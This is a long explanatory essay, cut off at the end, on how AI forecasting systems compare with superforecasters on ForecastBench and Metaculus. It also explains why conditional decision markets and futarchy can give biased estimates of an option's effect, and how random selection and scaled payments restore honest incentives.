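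One test question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it didn't. In one run, the model lowered its forecast to 5% after its first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the forecast to 65% after reading about President Trump's executive order and finding that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches turned up nothing useful. It then found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which take a long time to update, and submitted 28%.

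The program runs the model five times on each question and averages the forecasts, because different searches can lead to quite different answers. Over many questions, averaging helps by cancelling erratic errors, but it gives no extra weight to a run that finds a decisive fact. On the WorldAtlas question, one run noticed the fixed images, but the other four pulled the average away from its forecast, to 57%.

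Murphy averages the runs' log-odds instead of their probabilities. For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% correspond to odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, which combine into odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. A simple average would be 30%. When the runs disagree a lot, Murphy moves the result towards 50%. Finally, it corrects for past overconfidence or underconfidence. If events it put at 80% have happened only 70% of the time, it lowers a new 80% forecast to something closer to 70%.

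Each run's forecast must be between 5% and 95%, which limits the damage when the model is confidently wrong. This rule has little effect on the Brier score. If an event has a 1% chance, forecasting 5% worsens the expected score by only 0.0016. But a government asking about a disaster with a 1% chance would be told it was five times as likely as it is, unless the final correction undoes the error.

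Other systems divide the work differently. The system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, breaks a question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for such systems, describes an earlier winner that wrote two reports, an "outside view" on how often similar events have happened and an "inside view" on the details of the case. The system then collected five predictions from three models.

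Sub-questions seem to make forecasts more accurate. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that sub-questions improved the average Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132.

AI forecasts are also cheaper and faster than human ones. FutureSearch's forecast about the common cold took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources, according to Astral Codex Ten. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. At the lower price, a city could get forecasts for hundreds of preschool designs instead of one or two.

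### Training on questions that have already resolved

Developers often test an AI forecaster on questions whose outcomes are already known. They restrict it to information available before the outcome, ask for a probability and score it against the answer. They can repeat the test with different instructions as often as they like, which isn't possible with human forecasters because people can't forget what happened. Some developers also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, to strengthen reasoning that leads to good forecasts.

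Such a test, called a backtest, is misleading if the answer leaks. The model may have learned the outcome during its original training. A search limited to pages from before March may still return a February page that somebody updated in June. In the experiment by Bosse and colleagues, finding the answers to only about 6% of the questions would have helped a system as much as using sub-questions did.

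To keep answers from leaking to the models, Murphy used questions from after their training data ended and restricted searches by date. A second model screened the search results, and the program cut off data series at the forecast date and blocked websites that would settle the question. A later audit estimated the remaining leakage at about 1.5%. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that methods scored about the same in its backtest as in a live competition, but the comparison covers only one week of live questions.

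Bosse and colleagues avoided much of the problem by collecting and storing their web research in October 2025, before anyone knew the answers. Models released later could then forecast from the same material. But this fails if a newer model's training data include the outcome, so tests that collect every forecast before the event are still the most convincing.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about the future. Models therefore can't have seen the answers in training, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia. A typical one is whether a company's share price will be higher in 30 days than today. The other half are "market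 questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

Different forecasters answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour those who got easy ones. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 60% and the event happened, that score is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09, so her adjusted score is −0.07. A negative adjusted score means she did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

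In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The data therefore don't show a difference in accuracy, but they don't prove that there is none. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like judgement because many concern one-off events.

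The human score comes from one set of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Today's AI systems answered none of those questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from an unusual mix of questions and found that correcting for this hardly changed their score. Their score on market questions is still uncertain, at −0.0173 with a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Cassi's is −0.0220, with an interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055.

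Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, whereas those in ForecastBench worked largely alone and made few updates. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but it is right that ForecastBench didn't test its usual service. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that the human benchmark is the median of a whole group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than any particular member's. This helps the human side, but Cassi's system also combines several models.

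Another objection is that most of the questions resolved so far are short-term. Forecasters answer dataset questions for up to eight dates, some years away, but only forecasts for the early dates can be scored yet. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that this favours AI systems, because short-term questions with plenty of data require less judgement. It also quotes a superforecaster who worries that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

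The institute plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early October. The new round will replace the old baseline, but Good Judgment's objection about teamwork will still apply if the superforecasters again work alone and forecast once.

### How much the systems add to the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and could get a respectable score by repeating it. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

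Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and that none did significantly better after a correction for testing so many entries. The adjusted scores compare entries with the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes the comparison as being with the price forecasters saw, ten days earlier. The due-date price is a little more accurate. Forecasters do only slightly better against the earlier price, since about three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard score no higher than someone who copied that price.

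Cassi's system and the superforecasters are the most likely to have added information beyond the market price. On the benchmark's index, answering 50% to every question scores about 50 and copying the old market price scores 70.9. The superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Murphy tested five AI systems, including Cassi's, on up to 200 market questions, and none beat the market price by a statistically significant margin. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

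Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market while relying heavily on market prices. It adds that superforecasters were 100% sure of the September 2025 rate cut when the market put the probability in the low 90s, in percent. They were right, but their Brier score on that one decision was less than 0.01 better than the market's.

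Some AI systems have made money by betting against market prices, which is hard to do by just copying those prices. According to the Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 between June and September. These are successes that people chose to report. Traders can also pick the few markets where they think the price is wrong, while ForecastBench's entrants have to answer every question. About half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on the price.

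A city that wants to predict how its four-year-olds will be doing at thirty will probably have no market price to give the AI. On market questions, ForecastBench's simple baseline models score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. A system that can do research loses much less. When Murphy ran his program on Kimi K2.5, a cheaper model, its average over both kinds of question fell from 72.0 to 70.2 without the price. But its searches may have found other people's forecasts, and few people publish forecasts about one city's preschools.

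### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* avoids several of ForecastBench's problems. It compares ten professional forecasters with ten AI systems, or bots, on the same 99 questions, which resolved between January and May 2026. Metaculus picked the bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so no bot was chosen because of lucky answers to these 99. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss their forecasts with each other, teamwork that Good Judgment found missing in ForecastBench.

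On a yes/no question, the bots' score was

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probabilities that each team gave to what actually happened. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A score of −1.25 means that when the professionals gave the eventual outcome 80%, the bots gave it about 79%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average was −20.03, equivalent to about 65% against the same 80%. Good Judgment's reply says that the professionals have always led by a large margin, but the 2026 result no longer supports this.

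The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot, but they could see each other's forecasts while each bot worked separately, which weakens this as evidence for human superiority. Combining two to ten of the best bots gave better results than using the top bot alone, but combining all 173 did clearly worse than combining ten.

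The Metaculus Cup is a more public contest, with hundreds of entrants and about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. In the summer cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, according to the Hindustan Times. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

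Fifty questions can show that a forecaster is good, but they can't reliably separate good forecasters from slightly better ones. If every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%, the second will still have the better Brier score after fifty questions about 22% of the time. It takes about 340 questions for the expected gap between their scores to reach twice its standard error. The gaps between leading entrants may well be smaller than the one in this example, and with hundreds of entrants the winner has probably been lucky as well as skilful. Preseen, which came third in spring, didn't make the top five in summer.

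The human entrants may not have been the best in the world either. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, compares the cup results to "exhibition results". Still, three AI systems in the top five would be surprising if AI were much worse than good human forecasters, and the result fits what Metaculus found in its more careful comparison.

Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that people already predict such events nearly as well as chance allows. Forecasting tournaments over the next year or two should be a good test of this prediction.

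### Questions about what a decision would do

A decision-maker needs a forecast of what would happen under each option. The AI systems that the Forecasting Research Institute tested in about 2025 were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, they seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. One possible mistake is to confuse the chance that two things both happen with the chance of one given the other. For example, if there is a 50% chance that a party wins and a 10% chance that it wins and the stock market crashes, the chance of a crash if it wins is 20%, not 10%.

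The institute's experts declined to guess whether the AI systems of mid-2026 were better or worse at these questions than the average smart person. They expected a new benchmark to make this clearer within months.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not show a decision-maker what an option would cause. In an example from FutureSearch, Claude Opus 5 forecast the damage if Congress suddenly imposed a pause. It put the figure at 62%, mostly because Congress would probably act so drastically only after some disaster.

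One remedy is to ask the AI for separate forecasts under every combination of background conditions, then compare pairs that differ only in the decision. Ten yes/no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method will still give a wrong answer if the list leaves out a condition that matters.

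The institute's planned tests in the replayable game Freeciv would provide such a study. The researchers will need many replays because chance affects each game. If a decision raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, they will need about 800 replays with the decision and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. History can't be replayed, so researchers can measure an AI's errors about causes much more precisely in a game. The results will be weaker evidence of whether the AI understands schools or pensions.

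In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used a simulated world to test how well models forecast quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly change course, as in epidemics and financial markets. When asked for a range of possible values with probabilities, more capable models gave worse answers than less capable ones. Ordinary benchmarks could miss this weakness. On this kind of question, a model's general ability is a poor guide to how far to trust its forecasts.

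There is some evidence on how well people predict causal effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* collected forecasts of the result of a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. This is encouraging because a randomised trial measures an effect directly, but it was only one trial.

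Researchers can rarely score both halves of a conditional forecast outside a trial. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* describes predictions that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned before the 2020 American election. Forecasters estimated COVID deaths, GDP and three other indicators for the end of 2022 and 2024, first assuming Trump won and then assuming he didn't. Because he lost, nobody can score the first set, and the accuracy of the second doesn't directly measure the difference the election made.

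### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have most clearly done badly at predicting progress in AI, which could affect many other outcomes over the next few decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an exercise that computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters predicted future scores on tests such as MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Both groups' predictions were too low, and the actual scores were close to the highest values they had considered possible.

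More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. Five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably drawn level. Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15%, and Liang's bot won it. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, in 2026, and counts this among their failures.

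Events with a 5% or 15% chance sometimes happen. The failures are also related, because the same advances in AI raise scores on many tests at once, so forecasters who underestimated those advances would get dozens of questions wrong for a single reason. For these reasons, some of the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted doubt that there is a lasting problem. But a decision-maker who relied on those forecasts would still have been wrong dozens of times.

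Telling the AI to assume faster progress doesn't solve this. According to the institute's experts, a model told to do so raises its estimates on all AI-related questions without really working out the consequences. This seriously limits forecasts of outcomes such as adult earnings in 2051, which may depend heavily on how AI affects the job market.

### Forecasts over years and decades

Superforecasters keep some of their advantage for most of a year. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

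There is less evidence that superforecasters are more accurate than subject experts over about three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups' 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues have scored much longer forecasts, which specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders, which shows that knowledge can still help after decades, at least on some subjects. Astral Codex Ten calls this study the "lone bright spot" in research on long-term forecasting. But the researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change, so someone who always predicted "no change" would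 do well. The adult lives of today's preschool children depend on wages, technology and laws, which may change a great deal.

No comparable evidence exists for AI systems. The live comparisons with strong human forecasters cover weeks or months, while the city's question is about an outcome 25 years away, about sixty times as far as the longest questions in the Metaculus comparison. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British AI forecasting company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better over periods of years. According to the newspaper, good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously. The two AI systems that gave 7% and 8.8% chances of halving the rate of colds by 2040 have no record of forecasting 14 years ahead, so their forecasts are extrapolations from success on questions with much shorter horizons.

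Asking many long-term questions at once helps less than one might expect, because the same wars, recessions and inventions affect many of the answers. If the errors on 300 questions have an average correlation of 0.1, the questions provide about as much information as ten independent ones. A forecaster could do well on nearly all of them by guessing one big development correctly, such as the effect of AI on the economy.

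Researchers could avoid waiting for outcomes by training a model only on text from before, say, 1990 and asking it about the following decades. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI with no knowledge of modern events as the ideal test. They would have to exclude every later document, since even one modern history book would reveal the answers. Much less text also exists from before 1990 than a modern model learns from, so the test would probably underestimate what today's systems can do.

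Otherwise, researchers have to wait for the later ForecastBench dates. Developers replace their models several times a year, so by the time anyone can score an AI's ten-year forecasts, people will be using very different systems.

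## Getting honest estimates of an option's effect when the forecast decides

A forecaster with an excellent record can still mislead a city about preschool. The city wants to know how its four-year-olds would fare at thirty if it paid for the programme. A conditional market instead estimates how they will fare in the futures where the city does pay. Cities may tend to fund preschool when their tax receipts are rising, and children from prosperous cities do better anyway. A trader who knows this will pay more in the "funded" market, even if she thinks preschool has no effect.

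Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the chance of Y in cases where X happens, and P(Y | do(X)) for the chance of Y if someone makes X happen. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger who argues that futarchy fails because of this difference, illustrates it with vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that vitamin D itself lowers the risk slightly, if at all.

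The same thing can happen when a board considers dismissing a chief executive. Suppose a share is worth $300 and dismissing him would add $10. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the chair hates him and means to wreck the company, which would cost $60 a share whether he stays or goes. A chair who hates him dismisses him 90% of the time, and one who doesn't dismisses him 10% of the time. If he is dismissed, the chance that the chair hates him is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. Traders therefore expect a share to be worth about $268 if he goes and $298 if he stays. Dismissing him appears to cost $30 a share, even though it would add $10.

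Hanson calls this decision selection bias. It occurs when information that will influence which option is chosen also distorts a conditional price. In his blog post *Decision Selection Bias*, he grants that conditional and causal estimates can differ. His early slides in *Conditional Markets* already list the bias as a potential problem, along with thin markets. He and Dynomight agree that it exists but disagree about how easily a market's designers can avoid it.

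### Two coins

Dynomight's clearest example uses two coins, and the operator will flip only one of them. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. A contract on each coin pays a dollar for heads, and the operator refunds all trades on the coin that isn't flipped. Before the operator chooses a coin, everyone learns whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails.

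Someone who had to choose before learning whether B is the heads coin or the tails coin should choose A. But an early trader will pay much more for a contract on B, because if B is the heads coin, the operator will probably flip it and the trader will collect a dollar, and if B is the tails coin, the operator will almost certainly flip A and the trader will get her money back.

Let a be the chance that the choice goes against the revealed information, perhaps through a mistake. The operator flips B in two cases: when it is the heads coin and the choice follows the information, which has probability 0.59(1 − a), and when it is the tails coin and the choice ignores the information, which has probability 0.41a. The contract pays only in the heads case, so the early price is

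price of B = 0.59(1 − a) / [0.59(1 − a) + 0.41a].

If a is 5%, this is 0.5605/0.581, or about 96 cents. It falls to 85 cents if a is 20%, and to 59 cents if a is 50%, at which point the choice has nothing to do with the information. A's price is 60 cents in every case, because learning about B reveals nothing about A.

The price of 96 cents is a correct forecast, since B lands heads 96% of the time when the operator flips it, but it is a poor guide for anyone who has to choose a coin now. Relying on it would lower the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss could be far larger. If B had only a 30% chance of being the heads coin, its early price would still be 89 cents with a at 5%. Someone who immediately chose B because of that price would halve the chance of heads.

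Bolton Bailey ran the 59% example as a real market. Under his rules, the coin with the higher closing price would be flipped, and traders would learn 24 hours before the close what kind of coin B was. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. By the close, after the announcement, the prices did reflect each coin's chance of landing heads.

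Traders therefore behaved as the formula predicts, at least in a puzzle designed to test it. Giving the market complete control over the choice didn't correct the early prices. But we can't tell from this experiment how often real decisions resemble a choice involving a trick coin.

### Price, information, decision

Hanson accepts that such prices are biased, but argues that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then comes out, and that information influences the decision. In Bailey's market, the early prices came before the announcement and the closing prices came after it. A decision-maker who relies on the closing prices, and learns nothing more before deciding, avoids the problem. More exactly, people who know the closing prices must learn nothing further about the outcome from the choice itself.

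Hanson first recommends allowing trades by people with access to the decision-maker's information. In the boardroom example, suppose a colleague knows what the chair thinks of the chief executive and trades on it. If the chair hates the chief executive, the prices move to $250 with a dismissal and $240 without. If she doesn't, they move to $310 and $300. In both cases the gap is $10, the true effect of a dismissal.

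This works only if the colleague knows what the chair intends and has enough money to move the prices. A chair who means to wreck the company has good reason to hide her plan. There is also a danger, which Dynomight mentions in passing, that a chair who is allowed to trade could bet in both markets and then make whichever decision pays her more.

Hanson also recommends clearly announcing the time of a decision just before it is made, so that traders needn't worry about information that comes out later. A council with a scheduled vote can do this fairly easily. But his sample rule for futarchy averages the price gap over two weeks, to stop brief price movements from passing a bill. News on the tenth day can affect the result by changing later prices, so first-day prices are set before some information that may influence the decision. The bias will be small if little happens in those two weeks,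 which is probably true for most bills but not for one proposed during a banking crisis.

Dynomight devised a second coin example in which even the closing price is wrong. Every day the operator draws a whole number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, trading ends and the operator flips the coin with the higher price. If it is 2, the operator announces coin B's type. Any other number has no effect. The decision and the announcement are therefore equally likely to come first.

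If the decision comes first, the operator flips B because its price is higher. If the announcement comes first, the operator flips B only if it is the heads coin. The chance that the operator flips B is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, and the chance that B is flipped and lands heads is 0.59. B's price is therefore 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents, until either event happens. Half the time, the decision comes first and the operator flips the worse coin because B's closing price is biased.

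Hanson proposes opening a new market whenever a decision might be about to happen, where traders compare flipping A now, flipping B now and waiting. No information can come out between the trade and an immediate flip, so A would cost 60 cents and B 59 cents. If a deadline and the announcement are equally likely to come first, waiting is worth about 72 cents, because the chance of heads is 60% from flipping A without the information and 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, with it. Waiting would correctly have the highest price, and A would correctly be priced above B if waiting were impossible.

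So the proposal solves the example, but a city that could decide on preschool in any week of the year would need 52 three-way markets. The operator would refund nearly all the trades in the "now" markets, and there may be too few interested traders for so many markets. The market price for waiting would also depend on how sensibly traders expect the council to act later.

Advisory markets are harder to protect. Council members read the prices, hear from officials, argue and then vote, so new information almost always arrives between the price and the decision. Hanson's solution is better suited to markets whose prices determine the decision than to markets that only inform the people deciding, unless those people trade on everything they know and learn nothing afterwards.

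### Whether control by the market removes the flaw

Dynomight argues that letting a market's price decide whether to take an option doesn't make that price an honest estimate of the option's effect. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract pays $1 on heads, but the seller will scan the coin and refund the price unless heads is more likely than tails. A buyer would pay up to 60 cents, because her purchase stands only if the coin has the 60% chance. The same problem arises if, instead of a scan, the flip goes ahead only when the contract's market price closes above 50 cents. If other traders know anything about the coin, the flip is more likely to go ahead when the coin is the better one, so she should still bid more than 40 cents, even though the average chance of heads is 40%.

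A commenter under Dynomight's post replies that this applies only to bids that don't cause the flip. Paying 45 cents is safe as long as the price will pass 50 cents only if someone discovers that the coin is good. But if traders push the price to 51 cents without discovering anything, the flip happens and they have overpaid for a coin with a 40% chance of heads. Other traders who notice this will sell to them. According to the commenter, the price of an option that is going to lose can be much too high, because nobody loses money on the error, but traders correct it once the option looks likely to win.

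This is a good reply when no more information is coming. It doesn't help in Dynomight's second coin example, where B wins at 74 cents and nobody loses money on average by paying that price. Traders overpay when the decision comes first, but their gains when the announcement comes first make up for it.

Some critics call futarchy "parasitic" because they think traders can create the bias themselves, without any outside news. Their example is a bill to build a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. Suppose welfare is equally likely to be 0.70 in a good economy or 0.50 in a bad one, and the bull would lower either figure by 0.01. If traders believe that a country approves such monuments mostly in good times, they will treat approval as a sign of a good economy. Suppose the market therefore approves the bull 60% of the time in a good economy and 40% of the time in a bad one. Expected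 welfare is then 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.61 with approval and 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.58 with rejection, so the harmful bill passes.

A useful bailout could be rejected for the opposite reason, because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming. The critics argue that such beliefs are self-sustaining. A trader with private information about the economy can use these beliefs to guess which market will count. She then profits without tying up money in the market that the operator will cancel, while the public pays for the bull.

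Even a weak link between approval and good times would be enough to pass the bull. With these numbers, 53% against 47% would do. But the calculation assumes the link and doesn't show that trading would produce it. For the market to approve the bull more often in good times, its prices must differ between good times and bad, and traders can see those prices.

Suppose traders can tell from the prices that the economy is good. They then expect welfare of 0.70 without the bull and 0.69 with it. If "reject" contracts still cost 0.60, buying them is a safe bet. Either the bull passes and the buyer gets her money back, or the buying pushes the "reject" price high enough that the bull fails and she collects 0.70. People will keep buying until the bull fails.

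The belief can therefore survive only if traders are still unsure about the economy when the market closes, or if those who are sure can't afford to change the result. The critics themselves say the bias is worst when information is scattered and uncertain. This is a serious limitation, because scattered information is what people most need a market to combine. But the bull is only a thought experiment, and it doesn't show that bad bills would usually pass.

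In the comments under his post, Dynomight asked Hanson whether prices in general converge to P(Y | do(X)). Hanson answered that they converge to whichever estimate wins bets. If he is right, a market will produce causal estimates only when its rules reward them.

### How a forecaster gains by steering the choice

Even a forecaster who knows each option's chance of success may have a reason to lie. Suppose the chance is 60% for option A and 10% for option B. The decision-maker will choose the option with the higher forecast and score the forecaster only on that one, because the other will have no outcome.

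If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, where lower is better. If she instead says that A has a 5% chance, the decision-maker chooses B, for which she has honestly reported 10%. Nobody scores her false forecast for A, and her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. She gets a much better score by steering the decision-maker to an option with a 90% chance of failing, because its outcome is easier to predict.

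Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010. They showed that if a decision market always chooses the option with the highest forecast, no scoring rule can make honest reporting the best policy for every forecaster.

A market pays forecasters for improving on the previous forecast, so they may be tempted to steer the decision towards an option whose forecast they can improve. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she corrects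 the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to gain 2/9 of a point for her correction.

The company was wrong about solar, and the expert gains most if it invests in solar anyway. In general, such a forecaster wants the decision-maker to choose the option on which she has corrected the largest error, whether or not that option is good.

### Giving every option a chance

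Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solve this by choosing partly at random. Every option gets some chance of selection, and the decision-maker divides the score for the selected option by that chance. If s(A) and s(B) are the expected scores for the two forecasts, and the decision-maker selects A with probability 99%, the forecaster's overall expected score is

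0.99 × s(A)/0.99 + 0.01 × s(B)/0.01 = s(A) + s(B).

The chances cancel. Whatever she says about A, she can't improve her expected score by changing which option is likely to be selected, so she does best by making each forecast as accurate as she can. In the example with 60% and 10%, the two rules give these expected Brier scores:

| Report | Favoured option | Score for the chosen option only | Score divided by its chance |
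|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (A 60%, B 10%) | A | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Understating A (A 5%, B 10%) | B | 0.09 | 0.63 |

The division matters as much as the random choice. In the first coin example, suppose the operator makes 10% of choices by tossing a separate fair coin and otherwise follows the information about B. Half of the random choices will go against the information, so a is 5%, and B's early price is still 96 cents if contracts pay out as usual. Another solution Hanson mentions is to use prices conditional on random decisions, so that only trades followed by a random choice stand. B's price is then 59 cents.

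Scores can guarantee that honest reporting is the best strategy only if the decision includes a random element. Chen and colleagues prove this by considering two forecasters who disagree only about an option that has no chance of selection. Any given report has the same expected score for both, so no scoring formula can make each do strictly better by reporting her own belief. Dynomight proves a similar result for markets that cancel all bets when the closing price is too low. Changing the payouts for the bets that stand can't reveal what traders believe about the cases where bets are cancelled.

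Random selection means the decision-maker will sometimes choose the option with the worse forecast. If B has a 1% chance of selection, the overall chance of success falls from 60% to 59.5%. A company that makes thousands of small, reversible choices could easily accept that, and many already run random tests. But a legislature with 500 bills a year would expect to go against the better forecast five times. A 1% chance of choosing the worse option is far too high if that option might bankrupt the pension system.

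It also makes some payments very large. Suppose the forecaster receives $1,000 times her improvement in Brier score over a starting forecast of 50%, divided by the option's chance of selection. She gives B a 10% chance of success. If the decision-maker selects B and it fails, her score improves from 0.25 to 0.01, which is worth $240. Dividing by B's 1% chance of selection raises the payment to $24,000. If B is selected and succeeds, she owes $56,000. Her forecast for B earns her only $160 on average, but both sides need enough money in reserve to cover these rare cases. If the outcome takes 25 years, they may need to hold that reserve the whole time.

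The payments grow without limit as the chance shrinks, so Chen and colleagues derive the smallest chance that a given budget allows. If an option could require a payment of $250 before the division and the budget is $10,000, the option needs at least a 2.5% chance. With ten such options, the best one can get no more than a 77.5% chance, so the decision-maker will choose one of the others at least 22.5% of the time.

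The decision-maker also has to keep the promise to follow the draw. Suppose a manager uses a decision market to hire one of two developers, and the draw selects the one everybody expects to be slower. Chen and colleagues write that going ahead would be "simply not credible behavior". If forecasters expect the manager to ignore the draw, the slower developer has no chance of being hired, and forecasters lose their reason to be honest. A city could make its promise more credible by holding a public draw and passing a law that binds it to the result, but the council could still repeal the law if it thought the selected plan was worse.

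The proof also assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment and consider one report at a time. Someone who dislikes risk may refuse a contract under which she might owe $56,000. A forecaster who can report several times may mislead others, then profit by correcting their mistakes, as she could in an ordinary prediction market.

### Contracts that pay a hundred dollars

Most traders are used to buying contracts rather than having their reports scored. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how contracts can create the same incentives. A contract pays one dollar divided by the option's chance of selection if the decision-maker selects the option and the stated outcome happens. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the buyer gets no refund.

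If B has a 1% chance of selection and a 10% chance of success, a contract on its success pays $100 with a probability of one in a thousand. The contract is therefore worth 10 cents, which people can read as B's 10% chance of success. The same contract corrects the early price in the coin example. Suppose the operator flips B 95% of the time if it is the heads coin and 5% of the time if it isn't. The contract pays $1/0.95 when the operator flips B and it lands heads, so its value before the announcement is 0.59 × 0.95 × $1/0.95, or 59 cents. Coin A is worth 60 cents, so the better coin again has the higher price.

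Traders in these contracts can never lose more than they paid, whereas a forecaster under the scoring version could owe $56,000. The operator takes on the risk instead. Someone may pay only a few hundred dollars for 1,000 contracts on B's success, but the operator will owe $100,000 if the draw selects B and B succeeds. The operator can't know its maximum loss in advance, because traders may buy any number of contracts.

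Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could carry this risk. An insurer would sell bundles containing one contract on each possible outcome of an option. A bundle on B pays $100 if the draw selects B, whatever happens afterwards, so with a 1% chance of selection it is worth one dollar. Selling bundles doesn't affect the forecast, and the proceeds help to compensate the insurer for taking the risk. Even with insurance, the decision-maker still has to choose B 1% of the time.

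Traders would also find these contracts quite different from those in Hanson's futarchy, where people who bet on a rejected bill get their stakes back. Here, 99% of the time, everyone who bought a contract on B loses the whole stake, including those who were right.

### One adviser with a share of the result

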